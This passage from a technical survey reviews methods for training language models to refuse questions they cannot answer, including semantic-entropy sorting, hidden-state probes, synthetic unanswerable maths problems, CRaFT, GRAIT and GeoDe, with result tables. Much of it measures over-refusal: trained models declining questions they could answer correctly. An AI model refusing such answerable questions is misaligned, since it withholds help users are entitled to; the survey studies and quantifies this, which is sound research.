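Tjandra and colleagues acknowledge that the untouched model sometimes had the lowest distance. They suspect that 2,000 questions were too few. They also suspect that training only a small number of added parameters was too limited, because the trained models could not fully reproduce even their training targets. They tested only one starting model, which also graded the answers by comparing them with the references.

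### The model that judges entailment

For sentence answers, training with semantic entropy beat the original model on average only when Llama 3 70B was used to judge entailment. With DeBERTa, the in-domain distance was 0.411, worse than both labelled sorting and no training. For short answers, the choice of entailment model made almost no difference in-domain.

The two training sets that contain biomedical questions accounted for about four-fifths of the in-domain gap between the two judges on sentences. After training on BioASQ, the distance was 0.438 with DeBERTa and 0.353 with Llama. DeBERTa may be less reliable at recognising when two technical sentences mean the same thing. If it misses a match, the entropy rises, and a question the model can answer can get a refusal as its training target. If it merges two different answers, the model looks more certain than it is.

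The method therefore replaces reference answers with a helper almost nine times the size of the starting model. For 2,000 questions, the starting model writes 22,000 answers, and the helper makes up to 180,000 one-way judgements. That may still cost less than hiring experts to answer biomedical questions, but the result depends on the helper as well as the starting model's own signals.

### A second test with less encouraging results

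An and Xu ran the method again with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on ParaRel and asking for the shortest possible answers. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a model answers the questions it originally got right with how well it refuses the rest. The table gives this score for all three methods, and the share of all questions each model answered correctly before and after training with semantic entropy.

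| Starting model | Test questions | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Reliability: R-Tuning | Reliability: R-Tuning-U | Reliability: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ParaRel, in-domain | 48.8 | 45.9 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 68.4 | 24.0 | 49.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| | NQ | 37.1 | 9.4 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 40.0 |
| | SciQ | 65.3 | 9.2 | 39.5 | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ParaRel, in-domain | 44.1 | 28.0 | 82.7 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
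| | TriviaQA | 51.7 | 10.7 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 |
| | NQ | 27.6 | 6.7 | 38.7 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| | SciQ | 68.8 | 34.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 |

Semantic entropy beat labelled sorting in only two of the eight comparisons and beat R-Tuning-U in five. On new kinds of question, the trained models lost between half and six-sevenths of their correct answers.

This loss is much larger than Tjandra and colleagues' short-answer results suggest. One difference is the training data, since ParaRel's questions, unlike TriviaQA's, follow a few fixed patterns. The training method also matters. When An and Xu used the same data for reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, Llama still answered 47.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, nearly twice as many as after fine-tuning.

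### Cheaper estimates from hidden states

Sampling ten answers to every question in a very large set takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the activations it computes for each token. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of questions, classed each question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the hidden state at a single token. The classifier worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, as near the end of the answer.

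Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with similar ones trained on labels of whether an answer is correct. Both detected wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds of question, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. The probes were still less accurate than sampling ten answers.

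They also noticed that BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because their answers have few possible meanings. This can mislead a developer who sorts by a fixed threshold. With two possible meanings, entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so at seven of Tjandra and colleagues' nine thresholds a yes-no question would count as known even if the model said "yes" and "no" equally often.

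Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, use a probe of this kind to select training data. They sample answers to an initial set of questions, train a classifier on the hidden states, and use it to sort a larger set into known and unknown questions without further sampling. They then collect correct answers to the unknown questions and train the model on them, which cuts annotation and computing costs by about half. A developer could build refusal data by sorting questions the same way and pairing the unknown ones with refusals, although Yin and colleagues did not try this.

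Both teams choose the threshold without labels. Kossen and colleagues split the scores into a low and a high group so that the scores are as close as possible to their group's average. For scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.0, the cut falls between 0.5 and 1.8. This method adapts to the data, but it produces a high group even if the model knows nearly all the answers.

Yin and colleagues convert each score to 0 or 1 using what they call a dynamic threshold, chosen to minimise the squared difference between the original and converted scores. But the best threshold is always about 0.5, because the difference is smallest when each score is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. With ten samples, a question would count as unknown once two answers disagreed with the other eight.

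In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small student model to predict the whole distribution of meanings before the main model starts its answer. On TriviaQA and MMLU, the student's predictions were competitive with sampling for detecting wrong answers.

Token probabilities take even less computation, and Gabriel and Wang found them about as good as sampling for short factual answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token probabilities fail in very small models. In its example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose option D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model with that entropy would almost never produce four different letters in five samples at the same settings. The two measurements probably used different settings, so the example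 is weak evidence that sampling provides information that token probabilities do not.

### Later methods that bring labels back

Several later training methods use semantic entropy but rely on reference answers to decide what the model knows. *UAlign* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each question and replaces the reference answer with "Sorry, I don't know" only if all ten are wrong. It adds semantic entropy to the prompt, along with a confidence score equal to the share of sampled answers that are correct.

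Xue and colleagues tested what each signal added for Llama 3 8B by removing one at a time. Their truthfulness score is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or does not know and refuses. On in-domain questions, removing the label-based confidence score lowered the average from 43.7% to 41.0%, while removing semantic entropy raised it to 44.3%. On out-of-domain questions, the score fell from 55.9% to 52.1% without the confidence score and to 54.4% without semantic entropy.

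In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort questions into four groups by whether at least one of six sampled answers is correct and whether all six mean the same. Questions whose six answers are all wrong but share one meaning form their own group. Semantic entropy alone would put them with the questions the model answers correctly all six times.

The number of such questions depends on the model. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe trained on labels to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81) but worse for Qwen3 4B (0.84 against 0.89). Many of Qwen's wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe could still distinguish some of them from correct answers.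 Combining the two signals generally worked better than using entropy alone.

Semantic entropy works worst on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Average entropy was 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, both far below the lowest threshold Tjandra and colleagues tried. Their method would count most of these questions as known and train the model to repeat the misconceptions.

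## Questions and reference answers written by models

Label-free sorting misses confidently wrong answers because nothing in the model's replies shows that they are wrong. Checking replies against a reference answer catches them, and the reference doesn't have to come from a person. A language model can write a question from a document and then grade answers against that document. Developers can also have models write unanswerable questions, for which a refusal is correct regardless of what the starting model knows.

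### Marking answers against a document

Meta built refusal data from documents for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The process had six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
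5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Llama 3 did everything except supply the passage. Its marking should still be more reliable than its answers, because it can read the fact in the passage when marking but has to recall it when answering.

Suppose a passage gives 1874 as the year a chapel opened, and the model answers 1862 every time. Label-free sorting would count the question as known, but Meta's process would compare 1862 with the passage and produce a refusal. The check for informativeness is probably meant to exclude vague replies, which may fail to answer the question but don't state anything false.

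This method still sorts questions using labels, but a machine finds the labels in text, so they are only as accurate as that text. Meta noted that pre-training data is not always correct or consistent, and also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common. The rule in the last step is also lenient, like Wei and colleagues' rule that all 256 answers must be wrong, so a question that the model occasionally answers correctly would probably not receive a refusal. Meta does not report the number of answers per question or any results with and without this data, so we cannot tell how many answerable questions the process taught Llama 3 to refuse.

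*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to longer answers. The researchers chose TriviaQA questions that a 7B model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. A language model then used the search results supplied with each question to write a broader question, such as a request to introduce a tennis player and explain his nickname. A judge model checked every claim in the trained model's answers against the search results, which the trained model never saw. The researchers used these verdicts for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

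They combined this data with several other kinds, including unanswerable maths problems. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the requests in FactScore, which asks for biographies. In one version of the training, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the average number of claims per reply fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The average reply therefore had about six correct claims, up from five, and two wrong ones, down from twelve. In another version, correct claims fell to about three per reply, so the gain in accuracy can also mean losing useful information.

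### Writing questions that have no answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, built a test called UnknownBench from three kinds of unanswerable question:

- **Invented concepts.** The researchers put made-up names for animals, foods, medicines and other things into question templates. This gave 2,078 questions, plus 2,072 with real names for comparison.
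- **False premises.** They used FalseQA, an existing set of 4,730 questions, half of which assume something untrue.
- **Swapped nouns.** They took 3,000 questions from NQ and replaced a random noun in each with an invented one. "Who invented the telephone?" might become "Who invented the blorvane?"

Each kind comes with answerable questions for comparison. In 2023, GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no training as a chat assistant, hardly distinguished between them, refusing 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones.

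Liu and colleagues wrote these questions for testing, but the same techniques can produce training data. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had the starting model rewrite answerable questions into unanswerable ones, write replies explaining why they have no answer, and select the examples for its own fine-tuning. The resulting models did better than earlier methods on four types of unanswerable question. An explanation is more useful than a fixed refusal because it tells the user what is wrong with the question.

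In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made a set of unanswerable maths problems called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to change competition problems in one of five ways: delete a necessary condition, make a condition vague, add an impossible condition, make the question refer to something the rest of the problem doesn't mention, or remove the question. The model could choose the most suitable change or leave the problem as it was.

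In one problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1. The average of the rest is 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the starting point, the problem has several solutions. For example, the erased number is 37 if the run is 27 to 44, and 21 if it is 18 to 52. Given this version, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

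Using a refusal as the target answer doesn't require testing the starting model, but someone still has to check that the problem is unanswerable. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged 86.9% of o3-mini's changes correct, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often left a problem solvable or broke it in an obvious way. If the sample was typical, about one in eight of the o3-mini problems used in training was flawed. Any flawed problem that is still solvable teaches the model to refuse something it might have solved. The check was also difficult, and the reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

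### How much unanswerable data to use

Models can write this kind of data in almost any quantity. Von Recum and colleagues generated 8,000 examples for each of their 16 categories of refusal, and more than 7 million in total by varying the wording. It is harder to decide what share of the training data should be unanswerable questions.

Shi and colleagues tried five shares of unsolvable problems, from none to 50%, in reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems. The model earned a point for solving a solvable problem or refusing an unsolvable one. Training with no unsolvable problems made models refuse less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems (UMWP) before this training and 8% afterwards.

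The table shows what happened when 10% of the problems were unsolvable. Each cell gives the percentage without unsolvable problems first, then with them. GSM8K and AMC23 contain only solvable maths problems.

| Starting model | Refusals: UMWP | Refusals: SUM | Refusals: SelfAware | Correct: GSM8K | Correct: AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 73 | 1 / 94 | 90 / 88 | 55 / 47 |
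| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 2 / 90 | 9 / 99 | 90 / 85 | 57 / 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79 | 0 / 75 | 1 / 70 | 83 / 79 | 15 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 16 / 35 | 80 / 80 | 57 / 47 |

A share of 10% was enough for the three larger models to refuse most unanswerable questions, but the smallest needed 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%.

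These accuracy figures don't separate wrongful refusals from wrong answers, so they can't show how much the models over-refused. The drops on AMC23 are also uncertain because it has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost ten points there even though it had barely learned to refuse.

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper trade-off on a different task. It tested whether an assistant can recognise a person from a photograph, voice recording or description, find that person among several stored profiles, and answer a question about them. In about half of the test questions, none of the profiles matches the person, so the model should decline to answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by reinforcement learning with different ratios of answerable to unanswerable questions. The 1:0.6 figures are for their main model.

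| Answerable to unanswerable training questions | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| 1:0 | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| 1:0.6 | 40.9 | 26.7 |
| About 1:1 | 24.3 | 63.0 |

Oh and colleagues recommend a ratio of about 1:0.6 as a compromise. Their main model gave nearly as many correct answers as the 1:0 model, but fewer than half as many correct refusals as the 1:1 model, and fewer than before training. It responded correctly to 34.1% of all test questions, compared with 36.7% before training and about 43% for the 1:1 model. Correct refusals also depend on the rewards, ranging from 8.4% to 28.8% at 1:0.6 as the rewards changed.

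The best ratio also depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose only ten of every hundred requests concern a person who isn't in the profiles. Compared with no training, the 1:1 model would then give about nine fewer correct answers per hundred requests and only two more correct refusals.

### What unanswerable data costs in Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse unanswerable questions and identify what is missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples with reasoning and replies written by the larger DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on problems from SUM, about 30% of them unanswerable. A refusal earned a higher reward if its explanation matched a reference explanation, which a model had also written.

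Their test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
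| Trained without unanswerable data | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Abstain-R1 does better on answerable questions than its starting model, which was worse at answering and refused twice as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues' conclusion that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions is true in that comparison. But a model trained without unanswerable data gave about ten more correct answers per hundred answerable questions than Abstain-R1 and wrongly refused almost none. Learning to refuse therefore prevented much of the improvement that the rest of the training could have produced.

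This problem was smaller with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning alone. When the researchers instead added the reinforcement-learning problems to the fine-tuning data, with DeepSeek-V3's replies as targets, the model refused 78.4% of unanswerable questions, but it also refused 24.1% of answerable ones and got only 47.1% right.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt

The second row of the table shows that the starting model could already recognise many unanswerable questions. With five examples in its prompt, only one of which was unanswerable, it refused 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. Training may therefore partly teach the model to refuse without such examples.

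A model trained with a reminder to admit ignorance may stop doing so when the reminder is removed. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Wang and colleagues included such an instruction in half of their training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

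Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. That would help a company that runs its own chatbot, but not somebody who downloads the model and doesn't know it needs the instruction. They give few details of this experiment, including which of their two models they used, so it is unclear how general the problem is. Still, a refusal rate measured with an explicit instruction should not be taken as the rate without one.

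### Questions nobody can answer and facts one model lacks

A model can learn to spot an invented animal or a missing condition from the question alone. But nothing in "Where is Benedict located?" shows that PaLM 2-S doesn't know the answer. A model could therefore learn to refuse every unanswerable question and still guess when asked about real facts it doesn't know.

Shi and colleagues' results on SelfAware don't resolve this concern, because they show only that refusals carry over from one kind of unanswerable question to another. Training on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of general-knowledge questions from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located.

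Abstain-R1 allows a rough check because its test includes answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Adding unanswerable training data increased refusals by about 20 per hundred answerable questions. Correct answers fell by 10.3 and wrong ones by 9.6. Refusing at random would have removed about 13.5 correct answers and 6.4 wrong ones, so the model was only slightly better than chance at refusing the questions it would have got wrong. The estimate is approximate because it compares two separately trained models, but it suggests that learning to spot unanswerable questions does little to help a model recognize its own errors.

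Wang and colleagues report a larger change on real facts. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, one version of their training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. These changes can't be attributed to the unanswerable maths problems alone, because the training also included ordinary trivia questions and rewarded refusing slightly more than answering wrongly.

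Evidence for transfer in the opposite direction is stronger. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on real questions and refused most unanswerable questions. Some of these refusals may reflect general caution, which Becker and colleagues' model also showed.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained on 656 questions that all have answers, though the model doesn't know many of them. They then tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that includes false premises, missing context and questions with no known answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, their reinforcement-learning method averaged an F1 score of 71.9% for refusals. Because they compared it with other trained models, the score doesn't show how much of the ability came from the training. The starting model mattered more than the training method on unanswerable maths word problems, where Qwen3-8B scored above 90% with every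 method they tried and Llama scored about 75% to 79%.

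## Why models trained this way refuse questions they can answer

Refusal training usually makes models refuse some questions they would have answered correctly, along with those they would have got wrong. When tested on new subjects in ParaRel, R-Tuning-R's models refused more than a third of the questions their starting models had got right. CoKE's 7B model refused 22% of the trivia questions it had known the answers to. Since late 2024, several groups have looked for causes in the training data and tried to remove them by selecting examples more carefully. Their methods mostly make models better at choosing which questions to refuse, but don't necessarily reduce how many they refuse.

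### Similar questions with opposite targets

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* attributes over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data and proposes a method called CRaFT to remove both. Static conflict occurs when the model represents two questions almost identically but their targets are opposite. For example, a model might be able to give the date of one minor treaty but not another. If the data pairs the question about the first treaty with a date and the question about the second with "I don't know", the model has little basis for distinguishing them and may learn to refuse both.

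To measure static conflict, the researchers took the model's internal representation of each question from its last layer. They matched each question whose target was a refusal with the most similar question whose target was an answer. The conflict rate is the share of refusal questions whose match has a cosine similarity above 0.97. Sorting questions by correctness alone produced many such pairs, and the rate fell when the researchers also considered the model's certainty.

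Certainty here means how much the model's answers agree, whether or not they are right. For open questions, the researchers sampled ten answers, turned each into a vector with a small language model, and averaged the similarity between pairs. For multiple-choice questions, they used the negative entropy of the four options' probabilities. Correctness is the share of the ten answers that exactly match the reference for open questions, and the probability of the right option for multiple-choice questions.

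One argument is that certainty changes gradually between similar questions, while correctness can change abruptly. The mathematical explanation given for this is doubtful, because the probability of any particular option also changes smoothly with the model's representation. A simpler reason is that correctness depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.6 and option C a probability of 0.1 on each of two similar questions. Its certainty is the same on both, but its correctness (the probability it assigns to the right answer) is 0.6 if the answer is B and 0.1 if it is C.

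### Knowledge that changes during training

Dynamic conflict occurs because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. The developer sorts the questions into known and unknown only once, before training. If the model becomes able to answer an unknown question during training, the target answer is still "I don't know", so the model learns to refuse a question it could now get right.

CRaFT looks for these questions with a rehearsal, in which the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on 1,000 questions that the model already answered correctly with near certainty. They then measured the copy's correctness on all the training questions. Since the rehearsal contains almost nothing new to the model, they take any change in correctness as a sign of how fine-tuning itself shifts the model's knowledge.

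Llama 3 8B Instruct's correctness rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the figure was only 12%, or 23% after a rehearsal with 8,000 questions. The 69% doesn't mean that most of the unknown questions became known, because these figures count any rise, even one from 0.10 to 0.12 in the probability of the right option. On TriviaQA, sampling ten new answers would also produce some rises by chance.

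The full method has six steps:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness and certainty on every training question.
2. Carry out the rehearsal and measure correctness again.
3. Mark a question as known if its original correctness reaches a threshold.
4. Mark it as unknown if its original correctness was below the threshold and fell further in the rehearsal. Discard it if its correctness rose or stayed the same.
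5. Keep the most certain known questions and the least certain unknown ones, with four unknown questions for each known one.
6. Replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original starting model.

Like CoKE, CRaFT discards the questions in the middle. It also discards many confidently wrong answers. The labels identify these questions as unknown, but the fifth step keeps only the unknown questions with the lowest certainty, so CRaFT leaves out many of the examples for which labels are most useful.

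### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

The researchers score their models with what they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which simplifies to

THS = c − w × (c₀ / w₀),

where c and w are the percentages of all questions that the trained model gets right and wrong, and c₀ and w₀ are the same figures for the starting model. Refusing questions at random gives a score of about 0. The cost of a wrong answer depends on the starting model. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 66.8% of MMLU questions right and 33.1% wrong, so one wrong answer cancels out two right ones. On NQ, where it got 40.3% right and 59.7% wrong, one wrong answer cancels out about 0.7.

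The table compares CRaFT with Cor-RAIT, the version of labelled sorting that uses only correctness. TriviaQA and MMLU are the in-domain tests, and NQ and ARC-c (a set of science exam questions) are the out-of-domain tests. The middle three columns give the percentage of all questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage answered wrongly.

| Starting model | Test questions | Before training | Cor-RAIT | CRaFT | THS: Cor-RAIT / CRaFT |
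|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 11.3 / 12.5 |
| | ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 19.7 / 23.3 |
| | NQ | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 | 4.7 / 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 / 34.0 |
| | ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 21.4 |
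| | TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 / 21.5 |
| | NQ | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | −0.1 / 0.4 |

CRaFT has the higher score in all eight rows, but it gives fewer correct answers in seven of them. Its largest gain is on MMLU with Llama 3, where it gave 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Cor-RAIT, but also about 11 fewer correct ones. It refused 37% of those questions, compared with 14.5% for Cor-RAIT. CRaFT chose its refusals better than Cor-RAIT did, but it still refused too often.

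The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately, and the results fit poorly with the idea of dynamic conflict. Models trained with the certainty filter but no rehearsal gave more correct answers, and more wrong ones, than Cor-RAIT on all four open-question tests. Adding rehearsal lowered the number of correct answers in six of the eight rows. If outdated refusal targets were a major cause of over-refusal, removing them should have raised that number.

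Over-refusal is also harder to measure when training changes what a model knows. Suppose a starting model gets 50 of 100 questions right. After training, model A gets 30 right and 20 wrong, while model B gets 30 right and 15 wrong. B is clearly better. But suppose B refuses 15 questions that the starting model knew, while A refuses only ten, and B makes up the difference by learning five new answers. B then has more over-refusal, and Yang and colleagues' honesty score would be slightly lower for B (79.4%) than for A (80.0%).

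### Choosing refusals by their effect on other questions

In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which refusal examples would make a model refuse questions it can answer. GRAIT sorts questions into known and unknown using a correctness threshold of 0.5, then chooses among the unknown ones by their gradients.

An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients.

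Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss for replying "I don't know" to question x. GRAIT averages these gradients over all the unknown questions to get gᵤ, and over all the known questions to get gₖ. It then calculates two scores for each unknown question:

refusal influence = ⟨g(x), gᵤ⟩

stable influence = ⟨g(x), gᵤ − gₖ⟩.

The refusal influence is high if training on x helps the model refuse other unknown questions, and GRAIT keeps the questions that score highest on it. The stable influence subtracts the effect on known questions. It is high if training on x teaches the model to refuse unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones. GRAIT uses it to set how much each refusal counts in training:

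weight(x) = exp(S(x)/τ) / average of exp(S/τ),

where S is the stable influence, the average runs over the selected refusals, and τ is 0.05. If there were only two refusals, with stable influences of 0.02 and 0.07, their weights would be 0.54 and 1.46. Known questions all have a weight of 1, and GRAIT keeps those with the highest correctness.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, again as the percentage of all questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage answered wrongly. The R-Tuning model here uses replacement.

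| Test questions | R-Tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT without weights | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 49.6 / 7.0 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| ARC-c | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 69.1 / 8.6 | 70.2 / 8.7 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 54.3 / 18.3 | 55.3 / 18.3 |
| NQ | 25.1 / 74.9 | 27.0 / 57.6 | 21.6 / 39.1 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

The weights had the effect Zhu and colleagues intended, but it was small. They raised correct answers in all eight combinations of model and test, by 0.3 to 1.7 per hundred questions, and barely changed the number of wrong ones. Selecting the examples had a much larger effect and made the models more cautious. GRAIT gave fewer correct answers than R-Tuning in all eight combinations. On NQ, GRAIT's THS with Llama 3 was −4.4, which is worse than refusing at random.

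A further experiment casts doubt on static conflict as an explanation for over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues kept the refusals the same and changed which known questions went into the training data. The trained model refused 43% of MMLU questions when the known questions were those Llama 3 knew best, 18% when they were chosen at random, and 11% when they were those it had barely got right. Barely known questions are the most likely to resemble unknown ones, so static conflict should have produced more refusals with them, not fewer. Compared with training on the best-known questions, training on barely known ones raised correct answers from 50.4% to 64.0% of all questions, but also raised wrong answers from 6.9% to 25.3%.

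Training on similar questions with opposite targets therefore seems to make a model worse at recognizing what it knows, without necessarily making it refuse more. A borderline question whose target is an answer teaches the model to answer when it is unsure. Removing such questions makes the distinction between when to answer and when to refuse clearer, but also stricter.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. The more a training example taught the model to refuse questions it couldn't answer, the more that example also tended to teach the model to refuse questions it could answer, with a correlation of 0.886.

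The training technique can matter as much as the data. When training on TriviaQA, the CRaFT experiments updated all of the model's parameters, while the GRAIT experiments trained a small set of added ones. With Llama 3 and data sorted by correctness alone, updating all the parameters produced a model that refused 41% of TriviaQA questions and 57% of NQ questions. Training only the added parameters produced one that refused 15% of TriviaQA questions and no NQ questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which cites both papers, still calls the effect of training data on refusals underexplored.

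### Dropping the borderline questions

GeoDe, which *Purging the Gray Zone* introduced in April 2026, uses a model's hidden states to decide which questions are borderline. It works as follows:

1. The starting model answers 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, and the researchers sort them into known and unknown with labels.
2. They train a linear probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly.
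3. The probe scores the remaining 77,600 or so questions.
4. The researchers keep the 25% about which the probe is most confident and discard the rest.
5. Questions that the probe marks as known keep their reference answers, and the others get "I don't know".

The probe multiplies each number x in the hidden state by a learned weight w, adds the results together, and adds a constant b. The total is positive for questions it considers known and negative for those it considers unknown. Dividing by the length of the weight vector gives the question's signed distance from the boundary between the two:

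d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖.

The paper's formula takes the absolute value of the numerator, which would make every distance positive, but the method needs the sign to choose the target and the size to choose which questions to keep. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a question at (3, 1) would have a distance of 1.6 and keep its answer. A question at (0, 0) would have a distance of −1.0 and get a refusal. A question at (1, 0.6) would have a distance of only 0.08, so GeoDe would probably discard it.

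The researchers compared GeoDe with a version of R-Tuning that uses replacement and with Probe-Tuning, which sorts questions with the same kind of probe but keeps the borderline ones that GeoDe discards. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. The table gives the reliability score that An and Xu also used.

| Starting model | Test questions | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
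|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| | NQ | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| | SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| | SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| | NQ | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| | SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| | SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The researchers also tried a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the model's answer. Across both probe positions, GeoDe beat Probe-Tuning in all 16 comparisons. Probe-Tuning beat R-Tuning in only seven, lost in eight and tied in one. Replacing the label with the probe's judgement therefore did little by itself, and the consistent improvement came from dropping the borderline questions.

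On NQ with Llama 3, most of GeoDe's improvement over R-Tuning came from questions the starting model knew. The answering part of the reliability score rose from 47.0 to 54.0, while the refusing part rose only from 78.1 to 78.4. This is better evidence of reduced over-refusal than the CRaFT and GRAIT results, although the answering score also depends on how many wrong answers the model gives.

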